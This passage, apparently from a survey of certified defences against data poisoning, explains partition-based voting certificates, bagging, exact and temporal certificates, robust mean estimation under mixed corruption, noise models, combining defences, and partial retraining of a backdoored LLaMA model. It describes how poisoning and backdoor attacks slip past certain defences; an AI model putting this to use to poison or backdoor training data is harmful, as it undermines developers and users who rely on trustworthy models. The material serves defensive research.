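Levine and Feizi count a modified sample as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may land in a different group. The count is lower if the hash ignores the modified part. For example, if the hash uses only an image's pixels, a relabelled image stays in its group and can affect only one model.

| Change to one sample | Cost with any hash | Cost if the hash uses only the image |
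|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 1 | 1 |
| Deletion | 1 | 1 |
| New label | 2 | 1 |
| Altered image | 2 | 2 |
| Altered image and new label | 2 | 2 |
| Replacement by another sample | 2 | 2 |

Under the certificate of 45, a mix of 10 insertions and 15 relabelled samples counts as 10 + 2 × 15 = 40, so the answer stays "frog". With 20 relabelled samples the total is 50, and the certificate no longer applies. If the hash uses only the image, each relabelled sample counts once, so the total is 30 and the certificate still applies. The defender doesn't need a separate proof for each combination of channels. This avoids the problem in the earlier example of 21 nearest neighbours, where the vote withstood either channel alone but not both together.

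The earlier example budget had 500 label changes, 300 altered images and 200 insertions. If the hash uses only the image, these changes can affect up to 500 + 600 + 200 = 1,300 groups. With k groups, even a unanimous vote certifies against changes to at most k/2 of them, so the defender would need about 2,600 groups, with 19 images in each.

Levine and Feizi also propose a variant for attackers who can change only labels. Because the images can be trusted, every model can learn from all of them, and the defender divides only the labels into groups. On CIFAR-10, the researchers train a feature extractor on all 50,000 images without labels, then train a small classifier on each group's labels. They sort the images and assign them to the groups in turn, which makes the groups more even in size.

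This label-only certificate fails if the attacker can also insert images. One new image can shift all the later ones into other groups and alter the feature extractor that every model shares. A defender who faces both label changes and insertions could instead use an extractor trained on data that attackers can't tamper with, and assign images to groups with a hash. The ordinary DPA certificate would then apply.

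### The accuracy of small groups

More groups allow larger certificates, but each model learns from less data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the attack size at which half of all test images are still correctly classified and certified. Attack size is the number of samples inserted or deleted for DPA, and the number of labels changed for the label-only variant.

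| Method | Groups | Images per group | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| DPA | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| DPA | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | – |
| Label-only | 50 | 1,000 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| Label-only | 250 | 200 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| Label-only | 1,000 | 50 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |

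DPA has no median certificate with 1,000 groups because the vote picks the correct class less than half the time. The example of 150 votes to 60 was also more favorable than is typical, since the correct class gets about 88 votes on average with 250 groups.

Voting with 50 groups is more than 20 points less accurate than the undefended models that Alex and colleagues trained, though they used a different network. BaDLoss lowered accuracy by about three points on the same dataset. Voting loses less accuracy when the task is easy. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, voting with 3,000 groups of 20 images still reached 93.36% accuracy, with a median certificate of 509.

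### Using each sample in several models

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gets larger certificates from the same amount of data per model. It divides the dataset into k × d small parts and gives each part to d models, so there are k × d models and each still sees 1/k of the data. One poisoned sample reaches d models, which is still 1/k of the total.

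The gain comes from using the actual votes of those d models. Suppose eight models use a certain part, and five of them vote "frog", two "truck" and one "horse". If a poisoned sample in that part turns all eight votes to "truck", the gap between "frog" and "truck" narrows by two for each frog vote and by one for the horse vote, a total of 11, since the two truck votes don't change. Under DPA's worst-case assumption, the total would be 16.

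With k = 50 and d = 32, which requires 1,600 models, the share of CIFAR-10 test images certified against ten insertions or deletions rose from 46.44% to 50.31%, and the share certified against 20 rose from 19.36% to 19.93%. Accuracy stayed at about 70%. Both gains are less than four points, while the computation grows 32-fold because each model trains on as much data as in DPA.

These figures treat each test image separately, as if the attacker could choose new poison for every one. A real attacker has to use one set of poisoned samples against all their targets. For DPA with 50 groups, Wang, Levine and Feizi could certify 67.85% of the images individually against a single insertion or deletion, but no such attack could push overall accuracy below 68.79%.

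### Random samples and random noise

A defender can also train each model on a random sample of the dataset, a method called bagging. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) derives a certificate for bagging. If each model is trained on 1,000 random draws from 50,000 images, it has an 82% chance of drawing none of ten poisoned images. The poisoned images can therefore affect only about 18% of the votes, so a class with 75% of the votes would keep at least about 57%.

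The defender can train only a limited number of models, so the vote shares are estimates and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. According to Wang, Levine and Feizi, bagging methods certified less than 40% of CIFAR-10 images against ten poisoned samples with an error rate of 0.1%. DPA certified more than 46% with an error rate of zero. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) treats DPA and Finite Aggregation as special kinds of bagging.

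None of these certificates for a clean picture covers the same picture with a trigger, such as a patch, added. The picture with the trigger needs its own vote. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2022) covers both at once by adding noise. It trains each model on a random sample of the training set, after randomly changing some of the sample's pixel values and labels, and adds the same kind of noise to the test picture. The final answer is the most common one over many such draws.

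The resulting certificate has two limits, r and s. It holds if the attacker alters at most r training samples, with at most s changes in each, and makes at most s changes to the test picture. The proof compares how likely each outcome of the random draw is with and without the attack. A toy example from the paper has outcomes with these probabilities:

| Outcomes | Without the attack | With the attack |
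|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 50% |
| C | 10% | 40% |

Suppose the models predict "frog" in 95% of draws without the attack. In the worst case, the wrong predictions are all in C, which the attack makes four times as likely. Wrong predictions then rise from 5% to 20%, so "frog" still has a majority.

The certificate depends on the size of the trigger, so it suits some of the attacks in the earlier experiments better than others. A four-pixel checkerboard changes at most 12 numbers in a colour image, plus the label. A pattern blended over a whole CIFAR-10 image can change all 3,072, so a useful certificate is unlikely. The threat model also excludes inserted and deleted samples. Zhang and colleagues tested BagFlip on images and malware, and report that its certificates were better than those of earlier methods against backdoors and at least as good against attacks without triggers.

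### Exact certificates

DPA's proof assumes that a single poisoned sample is always enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many are actually needed when attackers change only labels.

Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3 for "frog" over "truck", and "frog" wins ties. The attacker has to change the votes of three models, so DPA's certificate is 2. If the three easiest votes to change require 15, 20 and 25 changed labels, the attacker has to change 60 labels, and the certificate is 59. In general, computing the certificate requires finding the fewest changed labels that can change the outcome of the vote, which a computer can do quickly even for many models.

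To find out how many changed labels each model can withstand, Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the fact that an infinitely wide neural network behaves like a much simpler model, which compares the test image with every training image. With two classes and a setting that strongly limits how closely the model fits its data, the prediction is the sign of

Σ yᵢQᵢ

where yᵢ is the label of training image i, written as +1 or −1, and Qᵢ measures its similarity to the test image. Changing a label reverses the sign of its term, so the best attack changes the labels with the largest contributions first. If the contributions are 3, 3, 2, 1, −1 and −1, the total is 7. Changing one label lowers it to 1 and changing a second lowers it to −5, so the exact certificate is 1.

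On CIFAR-10, one version of the method had a median certificate of 219 changed labels with 10 groups and 173 with 1,000 groups, so dividing the data further weakened the guarantee. A single model trained on the undivided data still certified some test images against 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the dataset. Levine and Feizi's label-only method can't certify against more than 500 changed labels, half its largest number of groups. However, its median of 392 is higher than 219, even though Mohgaonkar and colleagues take their median over correctly classified images only.

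The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, though the error shrinks as a real network gets wider. The CIFAR-10 network had a single linear hidden layer on top of features from a pre-trained extractor, so it was close to a linear classifier. Poisoned images could damage the extractor, as in the label-only variant of DPA.

Exact answers are hard to compute in general, even for linear classifiers. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ask how many labels an attacker must change before some linear classifier fits all the labels and also gives the answer the attacker wants on a test point. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid this difficulty by holding the training method fixed.

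Gupta and colleagues instead compute a lower bound by dividing the dataset into small parts, solving each one exactly and adding up the results. In one case, relabelling two of the thousands of training images was enough for a linear classifier to misclassify a handwritten 0 as a 4. The victim might not end up with that classifier, but the example suggests that some small certificates reflect real weakness and not just a cautious proof.

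For attackers who can also alter or replace samples, Sosnin and colleagues write the whole training run as one optimisation problem, whose unknowns are the poisoned samples, the parameters after every update and the final predictions. A solver searches for the most damaging attack while lowering a proven limit on the damage. If the damage from the best attack found equals that limit, no attack can do more damage and the certificate is exact.

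So far this works only at a very small scale. The models had a single linear layer and 80 to 320 training samples, and the solver had an hour for each problem. On a set of 100 samples, it found exact answers for up to five changed labels, where there are about 75 million ways to choose the five samples. For six or more, where there are at least 1.2 billion ways, it still gave a valid but inexact limit on the damage. The result applies to only one starting point and one order of the training samples. Faster methods that use looser bounds certified nothing on the same problems.

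### Certificates based on dates

An attacker who can post any number of samples can exceed every budget described so far. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit the attacker's time instead. They measure how long before the end of data collection an attack began (its earliness) and how long it lasted (its duration).

The defence trains a new model in each period, say each month, on the data from the last n months. The latest k models then vote. Suppose n is 1 and k is 24, and the task is to assign news headlines to categories. If an attack began in the last five months, the 19 older models can't have been trained on any of its poisoned data. If 13 of those vote "politics" and 4 vote "travel", then even if all five newer models vote "travel", "politics" wins 13 to 9, however many headlines the attacker posted.

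If each model learns from n months of data, an attack that lasted τ months can affect at most τ + n − 1 consecutive models. For example, with two months of data per model, a three-month attack can affect up to four. The defender doesn't know when the attack happened, so they check every possible run of four consecutive models.

Wang and Feizi built a test for such defences from 191,939 headlines in 41 categories, published by HuffPost between 2012 and 2017. Each month's model has to classify the next month's headlines. Most categories were active in only some months, so older models may not recognise newer categories. Including many old models to outvote those trained on recent poisoned data may therefore reduce accuracy.

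The guarantee assumes that attackers can't set a sample's date or remove samples from before the attack began. But someone who buys an expired domain can do both if the defender downloads the images again, because the new image replaces the old one and takes over its apparent age. To keep the guarantee, the defender has to store the original files and date each one by when they first downloaded it.

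### Certified budgets and real attacks

The combined CIFAR-10 dataset that Alex and colleagues used contained about 3,000 to 4,000 poisoned images. DPA counts each altered image as two changes, so this amounts to 6,000 to 8,000 changes, while DPA's median certificate covers 9. No number of groups that keeps the models usable would bring the certificate close to the number needed.

Certificates can protect some test images against smaller attacks. The Dynamic trigger needed only ten poisoned images, which count as 20 changes to the training set. With 250 groups, DPA certifies 34.01% of test images against that many changes, and Finite Aggregation certifies 37.56%. Narcissus alters 25 images, which count as 50 changes, and the certified shares fall to 13.55% and 15.79%. Even without poisoning, the ensemble classifies only about 56% of images correctly.

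An image without a certificate may still withstand an attack. If 500 patched images are spread evenly over 250 groups, each model trains on 200 images, of which about two are patched, and may not learn the patch. The vote could then stop an attack with far more poisoned samples than the certificate covers, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

A defender can apply the same proof to sources instead of samples by hashing each image's website address. Everything from one site then goes into one group, so a vote of 150 to 60 tolerates 45 dishonest websites, however many images each supplies. The groups will be uneven if some sites are much larger than others, so a cap on the number of images from each site is still useful. Grouping by site doesn't help against a dishonest annotator, who may label images from every site.

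### How much poison any defence can tolerate

The weak results on CIFAR-10 may not be a fault of voting. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit for every possible defence. If the best learning method needs at least n clean samples to predict an input accurately, then with a training set of N samples no defence can tolerate more than roughly

N / n

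poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. They assume an attacker who can insert and delete samples and knows what clean data looks like. If one sample in n is poisoned, then any n samples contain one poisoned sample on average, so the learner can't count on seeing enough clean data.

Suppose the correct answer depends on which of two distributions the data came from, and changing only 1% of the samples would turn data from one into data from the other. A learner needs on the order of 100 clean samples to tell the distributions apart. An attacker who can change about 1% of the dataset can make them indistinguishable, however large the dataset is.

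Wang, Levine and Feizi proved the limit for three simplified tasks, but it is a conjecture for others. In the first task, the samples already fall into perfect clusters and the learner only has to match each cluster to a label. In the second, the inputs have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorise each one. In the third, the classes are overlapping round clouds of points.

The cluster task may explain a surprising result from Levine and Feizi. For distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, a special version of their label-only method certified every correctly classified image against 5,952 changed labels out of 13,007. Once good features have separated the two digits, a learner needs very few labels to tell which is which, so n is tiny and an attacker has to change almost half of all the training labels.

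If the conjecture is true, DPA is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each model uses the most data-efficient learning method. Splitting N training samples into groups of n gives N/n votes. If the correct class leads by 40% of the votes, the certificate is 0.2 × N/n poisoned samples. For CIFAR-10 with groups of 1,000, this is 10, close to the measured median of 9.

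Learning from fewer samples would then allow larger certificates. Wang, Levine and Feizi tried this by applying stronger random distortions to the training images, which gives each model more variety to learn from. On CIFAR-10, the models reached their old accuracy with half the data, so the researchers could use twice as many groups, which roughly doubled the certificates. On GTSRB, the certificates more than tripled.

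Under the conjecture, the tolerable number of poisoned samples also grows with the dataset. This is compatible with the finding by Souly and colleagues that a backdoor worked with 250 documents at every dataset size, because their models had ordinary training, while the conjecture describes the best possible defence. A defender who collects twice as much data and keeps the groups the same size gets twice as many votes. This is little help to someone training a large language model, which needs most of the available text to perform well. N/n is then close to 1, so the data can hardly be divided into groups.

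## Guarantees when every sample is shifted and some are replaced

Vote-based certificates count altered samples, so they give no guarantee against an attacker who changes every sample slightly. Someone who runs an image server, for example, could add a faint tint to all its pictures and replace a few of them. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data is wrong, has a theory of this combination for simpler tasks than training an image classifier, mainly estimating the mean of the clean data. Some filters depend on such averages, including the label audit described earlier, which compares each image with the average features of its class.

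### Two kinds of corruption

Treat each sample xᵢ as a list of d numbers. In global corruption, the attacker replaces up to a fraction ε of the samples with anything at all. In local corruption, the attacker may move every sample from xᵢ to x̃ᵢ, but a budget ρ limits the average movement. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, limit the average distance:

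(1/n) Σ ‖x̃ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ρ

Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, give the attacker more freedom. They limit only the average movement along each direction v, where v has length 1:

(1/n) Σ |v · (x̃ᵢ − xᵢ)| ≤ ρ for every v

They call the first version weak local corruption and the second strong local corruption. The difference is large when samples contain many numbers, such as the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. If an attacker adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number, the image moves about 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5. But the average movement along any one direction is about 0.08. Given enough images, the noise therefore fits within a strong budget of roughly 0.1, but it needs a weak budget of about 5.5.

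In the combined model, the attacker first shifts the samples and then replaces some of them. Pittas and Pensia note that miscalibrated sensors can cause local shifts, so the theory also applies when only the replacements are malicious.

### Why the usual remedies fail

Suppose 100 readings have mean 0 and variance 1. An attacker adds 0.1 to all of them and then sets five to 100. The sample mean becomes about

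0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.095

Almost all of this error comes from the five replaced readings. Without them, the mean would be 0.1, and no other method could reliably do better, because the shifted readings look exactly like clean readings with a true mean of 0.1. Only outside information can reveal a shift shared by all samples. A defender could compare the mean with that of a trusted set, but the mean of 250 trusted readings has a standard error of 0.06, so a shift of 0.1 would be hard to detect.

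With single numbers that follow a bell curve, discarding the highest and lowest 5% is enough to deal with the five replaced readings and bring the estimate back to about 0.2. Images are harder because each has 3,072 numbers. Taking the median of each number separately might leave an error of only 0.05 in each, but together these errors put the estimate 2.8 away from the true mean. A version of trimming that considers all directions at once gives the best possible error under either kind of corruption and under both together, but its running time grows exponentially with d.

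Practical filters use the variance instead. Outliers that move the mean far also increase the variance, as in Spectral Signatures. The five readings of 100 raise it by about 0.05 × 0.95 × 99.9², or 474. The variance should be 1 but is now about 475, so the filter removes some of the furthest readings and checks again. Once the variance is close to 1 in every direction, the remaining outliers can't have moved the mean far. If they make up a fraction ε of the data and add λ to the variance, they have moved the mean by at most about √(ελ).

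This argument assumes that the variance would be close to 1 without the outliers, and local corruption can break that assumption. With 1,000 points and a local budget of 0.1, the attacker can move the points by a total of 100. If they spend it all on one point, the mean changes by only 0.1, but the variance rises by about

100² / 1,000 = 10

In general, the increase in variance is ρ²n, so collecting more data makes it larger. With a million points, the same budget can add 10,000 to the variance.

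In this example, the filter could remove the point that moved, but its guarantee no longer applies because the data has a large variance before the attacker replaces anything. The defender could tolerate an extra variance of 10, but the attacker could then use that allowance when replacing points. If the attacker replaces 5% of the points and puts them all about 14.5 away from the rest, this adds 10 to the variance and moves the mean by 0.7. With an allowance of 10,000, the attacker could move the mean by 23.

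### A first bound and an open question

Nietert and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm for the combined problem, where "efficient" means that the running time grows as a polynomial in the number of samples and their dimension. They assume weak local corruption and clean data with a variance of at most 1 in every direction. Their algorithm estimates the whole distribution, and they measure the error by how far one would have to move the estimated distribution, on average, to turn it into the true one. When they look at the data along k directions at a time, the error is of order

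√(kε) + ρ + sampling error

The sampling error exists even without an attacker and shrinks as the dataset grows. For a mean, k is 1, so the attack adds an error of order √ε + ρ.

The algorithm finds every direction in which the variance is too large and scores each point by its squared distance from the mean along those directions. It considers only the highest-scoring points, a fraction 6ε of the data, and removes each with a probability proportional to its score. It repeats this until the total excess variance is small enough.

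The published settings suit a proof better than practical use. The algorithm ignores any direction with a variance below 2,500, so it would leave the five readings of 100 in the data. The guarantee allows this because it holds only up to an unstated constant factor. *Wasserstein Filtering* (2026), which presents a later method for replaced samples alone, is partly a response to such problems. It describes the algorithm's theoretical guarantees as strong but notes its "practical limitations".

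The bound is the best possible when the defender knows only that the clean data's variance is at most 1. But if the clean data follows a bell curve with the same variance in every direction, a method with unlimited computing time can reduce the √ε term to about ε. When 1% of the samples are replacements, the term falls from 0.1 to roughly 0.01 or 0.02. Nietert and colleagues asked whether an efficient algorithm could do the same. They suspected that this might be computationally hard, as it appears to be when the variance differs between directions in an unknown way. The comparison is plausible because local shifts also leave the defender unsure how much the good data should vary.

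### Stable data

Pittas and Pensia proved later the same year that there is no such obstacle, even under strong local corruption. They didn't need a new algorithm to estimate means, because existing filters work.

These filters rely on a property called stability. A set of points is (ε, δ)-stable around a mean μ if every subset that keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of the points meets two conditions:

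- its mean is within δ of μ
- its variance in every direction is within δ²/ε of 1.

In other words, deleting any small group of points hardly changes the mean or the variance. Researchers had already designed many algorithms that estimate the mean to within a constant multiple of δ when an attacker replaces a fraction ε of a stable set. Pittas and Pensia prove that if the clean data is stable, any of these algorithms also withstands local shifts, with an error of order

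δ + ρ

The harm from using both channels is therefore at most the sum of the separate harms, up to a constant factor, with no extra term for the product of the two changes as there was in the earlier linear example. The defender only has to change one setting, from δ to a multiple of δ + ρ, and some of the algorithms work without this change.

The value of δ depends on how often the clean data contains extreme values. The table is for an attacker who replaces 1% of the samples and has a local budget of 0.1. It leaves out constant factors and sampling error.

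| Clean data | δ | δ when ε = 1% | δ + ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 | √ε | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Variance 1 and bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Variance 1 and extremes as rare as in a bell curve | ε√ln(1/ε) | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The earlier bound gives 0.20 in all three cases. The improvement is modest here because the local shifts account for 0.1 of the error, and no algorithm can remove that part.

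### Why the filters still work

The proof starts from the observation that a local attacker can move only a few points a long way. With an average movement of ρ, at most a fraction ε of the points can move further than ρ/ε. The proof treats those points as if the attacker had replaced them, which the filter can already handle. For the remaining points, the average squared movement is at most about

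(ρ/ε) × ρ = ρ²/ε

This has the same form as the δ²/ε in the definition of stability, with ρ in place of δ. The remaining points are therefore still stable, with a parameter of order δ + ρ.

In the example with 1,000 points and a budget of 0.1, suppose ε is 1%. The proof sets aside the ten points that moved furthest, including the one that moved by 100. The attacker's best choice is then to spread the budget by moving 20 points by 5 each. The proof sets aside ten of these, and the other ten add about 0.25 to the variance, compared with the 10 added by the single point before. With a million points and the same ε, the limit is still 0.25.

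The defender doesn't need to know which points moved far, because the filter's guarantee follows from the existence of a large stable subset, which the proof establishes. The filter has to handle up to 2ε outliers, counting both the points that moved far and those the attacker replaced.

This completes the argument for weak local corruption. Strong corruption is harder because every point may have moved a long way, as in the example with noisy images, so setting aside the ones that moved furthest achieves little. For any single direction, a few points still account for most of the movement, but these points may differ from one direction to another, and stability requires one set that works for all directions.

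Pittas and Pensia solve this by treating the choice as a game. One player chooses which points to set aside, and the other chooses a direction in which to measure the movement. The player setting points aside can do well by moving second, because they then know the direction. By a standard theorem, they do just as well moving first if both players can mix their options, one by giving points fractional weights and the other by blending directions. Pittas and Pensia then show that blending directions helps the player who chooses them by at most a constant factor.

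Strong and weak corruption therefore lead to the same error for a given ρ. Converting the strong budget into a weak one to use the earlier bound would have multiplied the ρ term by √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images.

### Other tasks

The same proof covers estimates of the whole distribution, with an error of order δ√k + ρ along k directions. For principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data varies most, the harm from local shifts takes a different form. Suppose that a filter designed for this task would find a direction whose variance is at least 1 − γ times the maximum when the attacker only replaces samples. With local shifts as well, Pittas and Pensia prove that the shortfall is of order

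γ + ρ̄²/ε

where ρ̄ is the local budget measured relative to how much the data varies in each direction. The result requires ρ̄ to be below √ε. With ρ̄ at 0.05, the second term is 0.25 when ε is 1% and 0.05 when ε is 5%. It is smaller for the larger ε because the proof can set aside more of the points that moved far. A defender may therefore do better by preparing for more replacements than they expect, although γ also grows with ε.

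Small shifts do more harm when the task is to learn a transport map, a rule for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. Biologists use such maps to follow how populations of cells develop. Nietert and Goldfeld (2025, *Estimation of Stochastic Optimal Transport Maps*) again find that the errors from the two kinds of corruption add. But in the simplest case, the error from the shifts grows as √ρ, and they prove that no method can make it proportional to ρ. A shift budget of ρ = 0.01 contributes an error of order 0.1, ignoring a factor that depends on the dimension.

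Nietert and colleagues also use their estimate to choose a model, which is closer to what most defenders want. If the estimate is within τ of the true distribution, they pick the model with the lowest worst-case loss over all distributions within τ of the estimate. Its expected loss exceeds the lowest possible by at most 2Lτ, where L is the most that the best model's loss can change when an input moves by one unit. This works for models such as linear regression, whose loss depends on a few linear combinations of the inputs.

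*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticizes several earlier formulations for including possible outliers in the set of distributions the model must handle. Those formulations tend to treat outliers in the training data as if they would also appear in use, and their guarantees can get worse as the dimension grows. The paper models the outliers separately from that set and gives an efficient algorithm with an error proportional to √ε.

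### Attackers who choose what to replace

In global corruption, the attacker chooses which samples to replace. Many attackers can't do this. For example, someone who uploads pictures to a public form can add bad samples but can't delete good ones. Learning theory has a separate model for each situation. In both models, the learner receives labelled examples and predicts the labels of new ones. The expected fraction of examples that the attacker corrupts is η.

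With malicious noise, examples arrive one at a time, and the attacker controls each one with probability η. The attacker can replace a controlled example with anything, knowing the earlier examples but not the later ones. With nasty noise, the attacker sees the whole dataset before choosing which examples to replace.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 training pictures show frogs in snow, and η is 1%. A malicious attacker would get to replace about one of those 100 by chance. A nasty attacker could replace all 100, leaving no pictures of frogs in snow in the training data.

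In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026, first posted November 2025) compare the two kinds of noise. With unlimited computing time, the difference is small, because searching for the rule that fits the most examples gives an error proportional to η in both cases. They therefore consider only efficient learners. Whether nasty noise is harder for them depends on whether the learner must work for any distribution of inputs or only for one fixed distribution.

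If an efficient learner withstands malicious noise for every distribution, some efficient learner withstands nasty noise at the same rate. Its error is at most

1.01 × (e(1 − η) + η)

where e is the error of the original learner. If e is 5% and η is 2%, this gives about 7%. The main idea is that deleting examples has the same effect as drawing them from a slightly different distribution. A learner that works for every distribution also works for that one, and the difference between the two distributions accounts for the added η.

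The nasty attacker's other advantage is seeing the data before acting. Removing it relies on two earlier results. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) proved that attackers who can only add samples lose this advantage if the defender collects a larger dataset and trains on a random part of it. The attacker then can't tailor the poison to the exact samples the learner will use. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) extended this result to other kinds of corruption, including replacement.

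Blanc, Huang and colleagues also found that a common way to make learning more reliable can fail under nasty noise. The defender splits the data into parts, trains a model on each part but one, and uses the remaining part to pick the best model. Since the attacker sees all the data, they can coordinate the poison across the parts, including the one used to pick the model. The researchers devised a different procedure that works under nasty noise.

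For a fixed distribution, learning can be much harder under nasty noise than under malicious noise. Blanc, Huang and colleagues prove this under the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. They show that for any number r, there is a task that an efficient learner can solve under malicious noise at some rate η, while no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

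In the task they construct, some examples reveal the bits of a secret key, and the labels of the others look random to anyone without the key. Each bit appears in many examples. A malicious attacker can add examples that contradict the true ones, but the learner receives both versions and can detect that the bit is unreliable. An error-correcting code lets the learner recover the key from the remaining bits. The codes in this task contain few 1s, so a nasty attacker can replace all the examples that reveal a 1. The key then appears to be all zeros, and the learner cannot detect which bits have changed.

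The gap is much smaller for learners that ignore contradictions, meaning that adding the same input once with each label does not affect them. If such a learner withstands malicious noise at rate η, an efficient learner exists for nasty noise at any rate below η/2. A malicious attacker can imitate a replacement with two additions, one to cancel the original example and one to add the new one. The vote-based certificates also count a replacement as two changes. Under the same cryptographic assumption, the factor of two is unavoidable.

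A method that withstands added samples therefore may not withstand the same rate of replacements. However, the task with the unlimited gap is artificial, and Blanc, Huang and colleagues leave open whether natural tasks behave the same way.

### Backdoors in deep networks

None of these guarantees covers backdoors in deep networks. They limit the error in a mean, a distribution, a principal component or the predictions of a simple learner, and a backdoor may hardly affect any of these. If an attacker adds a four-pixel patch to 1% of CIFAR-10, the average image changes by at most 1% of the full range in those four pixels and not at all elsewhere. A filter could therefore keep all 500 patched images and still estimate the average image almost perfectly.

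The guarantees for malicious and nasty noise are about accuracy on inputs from the clean distribution, so a model with a working backdoor could satisfy them.

Deep networks also learn their features from the poisoned data, so the attacker can influence the features of clean images. The theorems assume that the clean samples are stable before the attack, and nobody can check this for features that the attack has influenced. A defender can use an encoder trained on other data, but the guarantee then covers the average feature, not the classifier trained on the filtered images.

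## Combining defences and testing the result

No defence described so far stops every attack without unacceptable drawbacks, so a defender will probably want to use more than one. Few researchers have tried this. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that less than 5% of the defences work at more than one stage, such as during and after training.

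### When a second defence helps

A second filter helps if it catches poison that the first one misses. Suppose an attacker has planted 500 poisoned images, and one filter catches 90% of them and another catches 80%. If their misses are unrelated, removing every image that either filter flags leaves only 10 poisoned images. If the second filter catches only poisoned images that the first also catches, 50 remain. The defender could keep more clean data by removing only the images that both filters flag, but with unrelated misses this would leave 140 poisoned images.

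Some filters seem to miss different attacks. On the combined CIFAR-10 dataset, Narcissus got past Spectral Signatures but was stopped by the filter that removes the images with the lowest loss. Each filter removed 15% of the data, so using both would remove at most 30%, or about 28% if the two selections were independent. Alex and colleagues didn't test the two together.

Methods that repair a trained model can also have different weaknesses. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, tried two of them on models with a patch backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean images left an ASR of 10% on pictures of clothes but 57% on pictures of faces. Pruning left 66% on clothes and 9% on faces. Using both might therefore work well on both datasets, but Duddu and colleagues didn't try it because they were studying combinations of defences with different purposes.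 The figures are averages over five runs that varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 38 points for fine-tuning on faces.

The most promising result for a combination is a preliminary one from Li and colleagues, in which unlearning followed by a removal method left an ASR of 3% or less. But they describe it in only one paragraph, without naming the dataset or giving figures for individual triggers. The reported clean accuracy is also puzzling. It was above 90%, but ANP alone had left it between 85% and 87%, so if the set-up was the same, adding another procedure made the model more accurate.

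### When defences interfere

Duddu and colleagues describe two ways in which a later defence can spoil an earlier one. It can overwrite the earlier defence's changes, as when further training erases something a model learned earlier. It can also suppress a weakness that the earlier defence relies on. For example, a model's owner may plant a harmless backdoor, called a watermark, to recognise stolen copies. In their experiments the watermark was a white patch on 10% of the training images, exactly like the attack they used to test poisoning defences, so a method that removes the attack's backdoor would probably remove the watermark too.

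Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, found that ownership checks conflict with both differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any single training sample, and training that makes a model resist small changes to its test inputs. They tried relaxing the settings, but found none at which both defences in a conflicting pair worked well.

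Duddu and colleagues turned the two causes into a procedure for predicting conflicts without training a model. Two defences at the same stage conflict if the second changes the whole model or every sample. Two defences at different stages conflict if the first relies on a weakness that the second suppresses. These rules gave the right answer for seven of eight pairs that earlier papers had tested. A simpler rule, that defences work together whenever they act at different stages, was right for four. On 30 further pairs, the new rules reached a balanced accuracy of 86% and the simpler one 36%. (Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to pairs that conflict and pairs that don't.)

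The procedure is less useful for combining two defences against poisoning. Duddu and colleagues left out data filters, which they considered too weak, and skipped pairs of defences with the same purpose. Their rules cover only the harm that a later defence does to an earlier one, but a filter can harm the defence that follows it. Anti-Backdoor Learning, for example, makes the model unlearn the images with the lowest loss. If a filter has already removed the poison, those images are clean, and unlearning them damages the model for no benefit.

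A filter can also invalidate a certificate. The proof behind Deep Partition Aggregation requires that one inserted sample affects only one group. If the filter compares samples across the whole dataset, one inserted image can change which other images it removes from any group. The defender can keep the certificate by filtering each group separately, but with 250 groups on CIFAR-10, the filter would have only 200 images per group to compare. Checking each sample by itself, such as by comparing its hash with a fixed trusted list, doesn't cause this problem.

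Even filters that don't interfere with each other discard more clean data together than either would alone. If BaDLoss removes 40% of a dataset and a second filter removes 15% of the rest, together they remove 49%. Rare classes may lose more, since both filters may flag unusual images. Duddu and colleagues note that outlier filters can also remove too many records from minority groups of people.

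### Retraining part of a language model

A defender who discovers poison after training can delete it from the data and train again. Sivapiromrat and colleagues tested whether retraining only part of a language model would be enough. They compared the parameters of a clean LLaMA 3.2-3B with those of a copy they had poisoned with several similar triggers. The embedding layer had changed most, followed by the MLP layers, which process each token separately.

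The researchers reset some of these layers to their values from before the poisoned training, then trained them for ten epochs on the same data without the poison. The model didn't recover properly without the reset.

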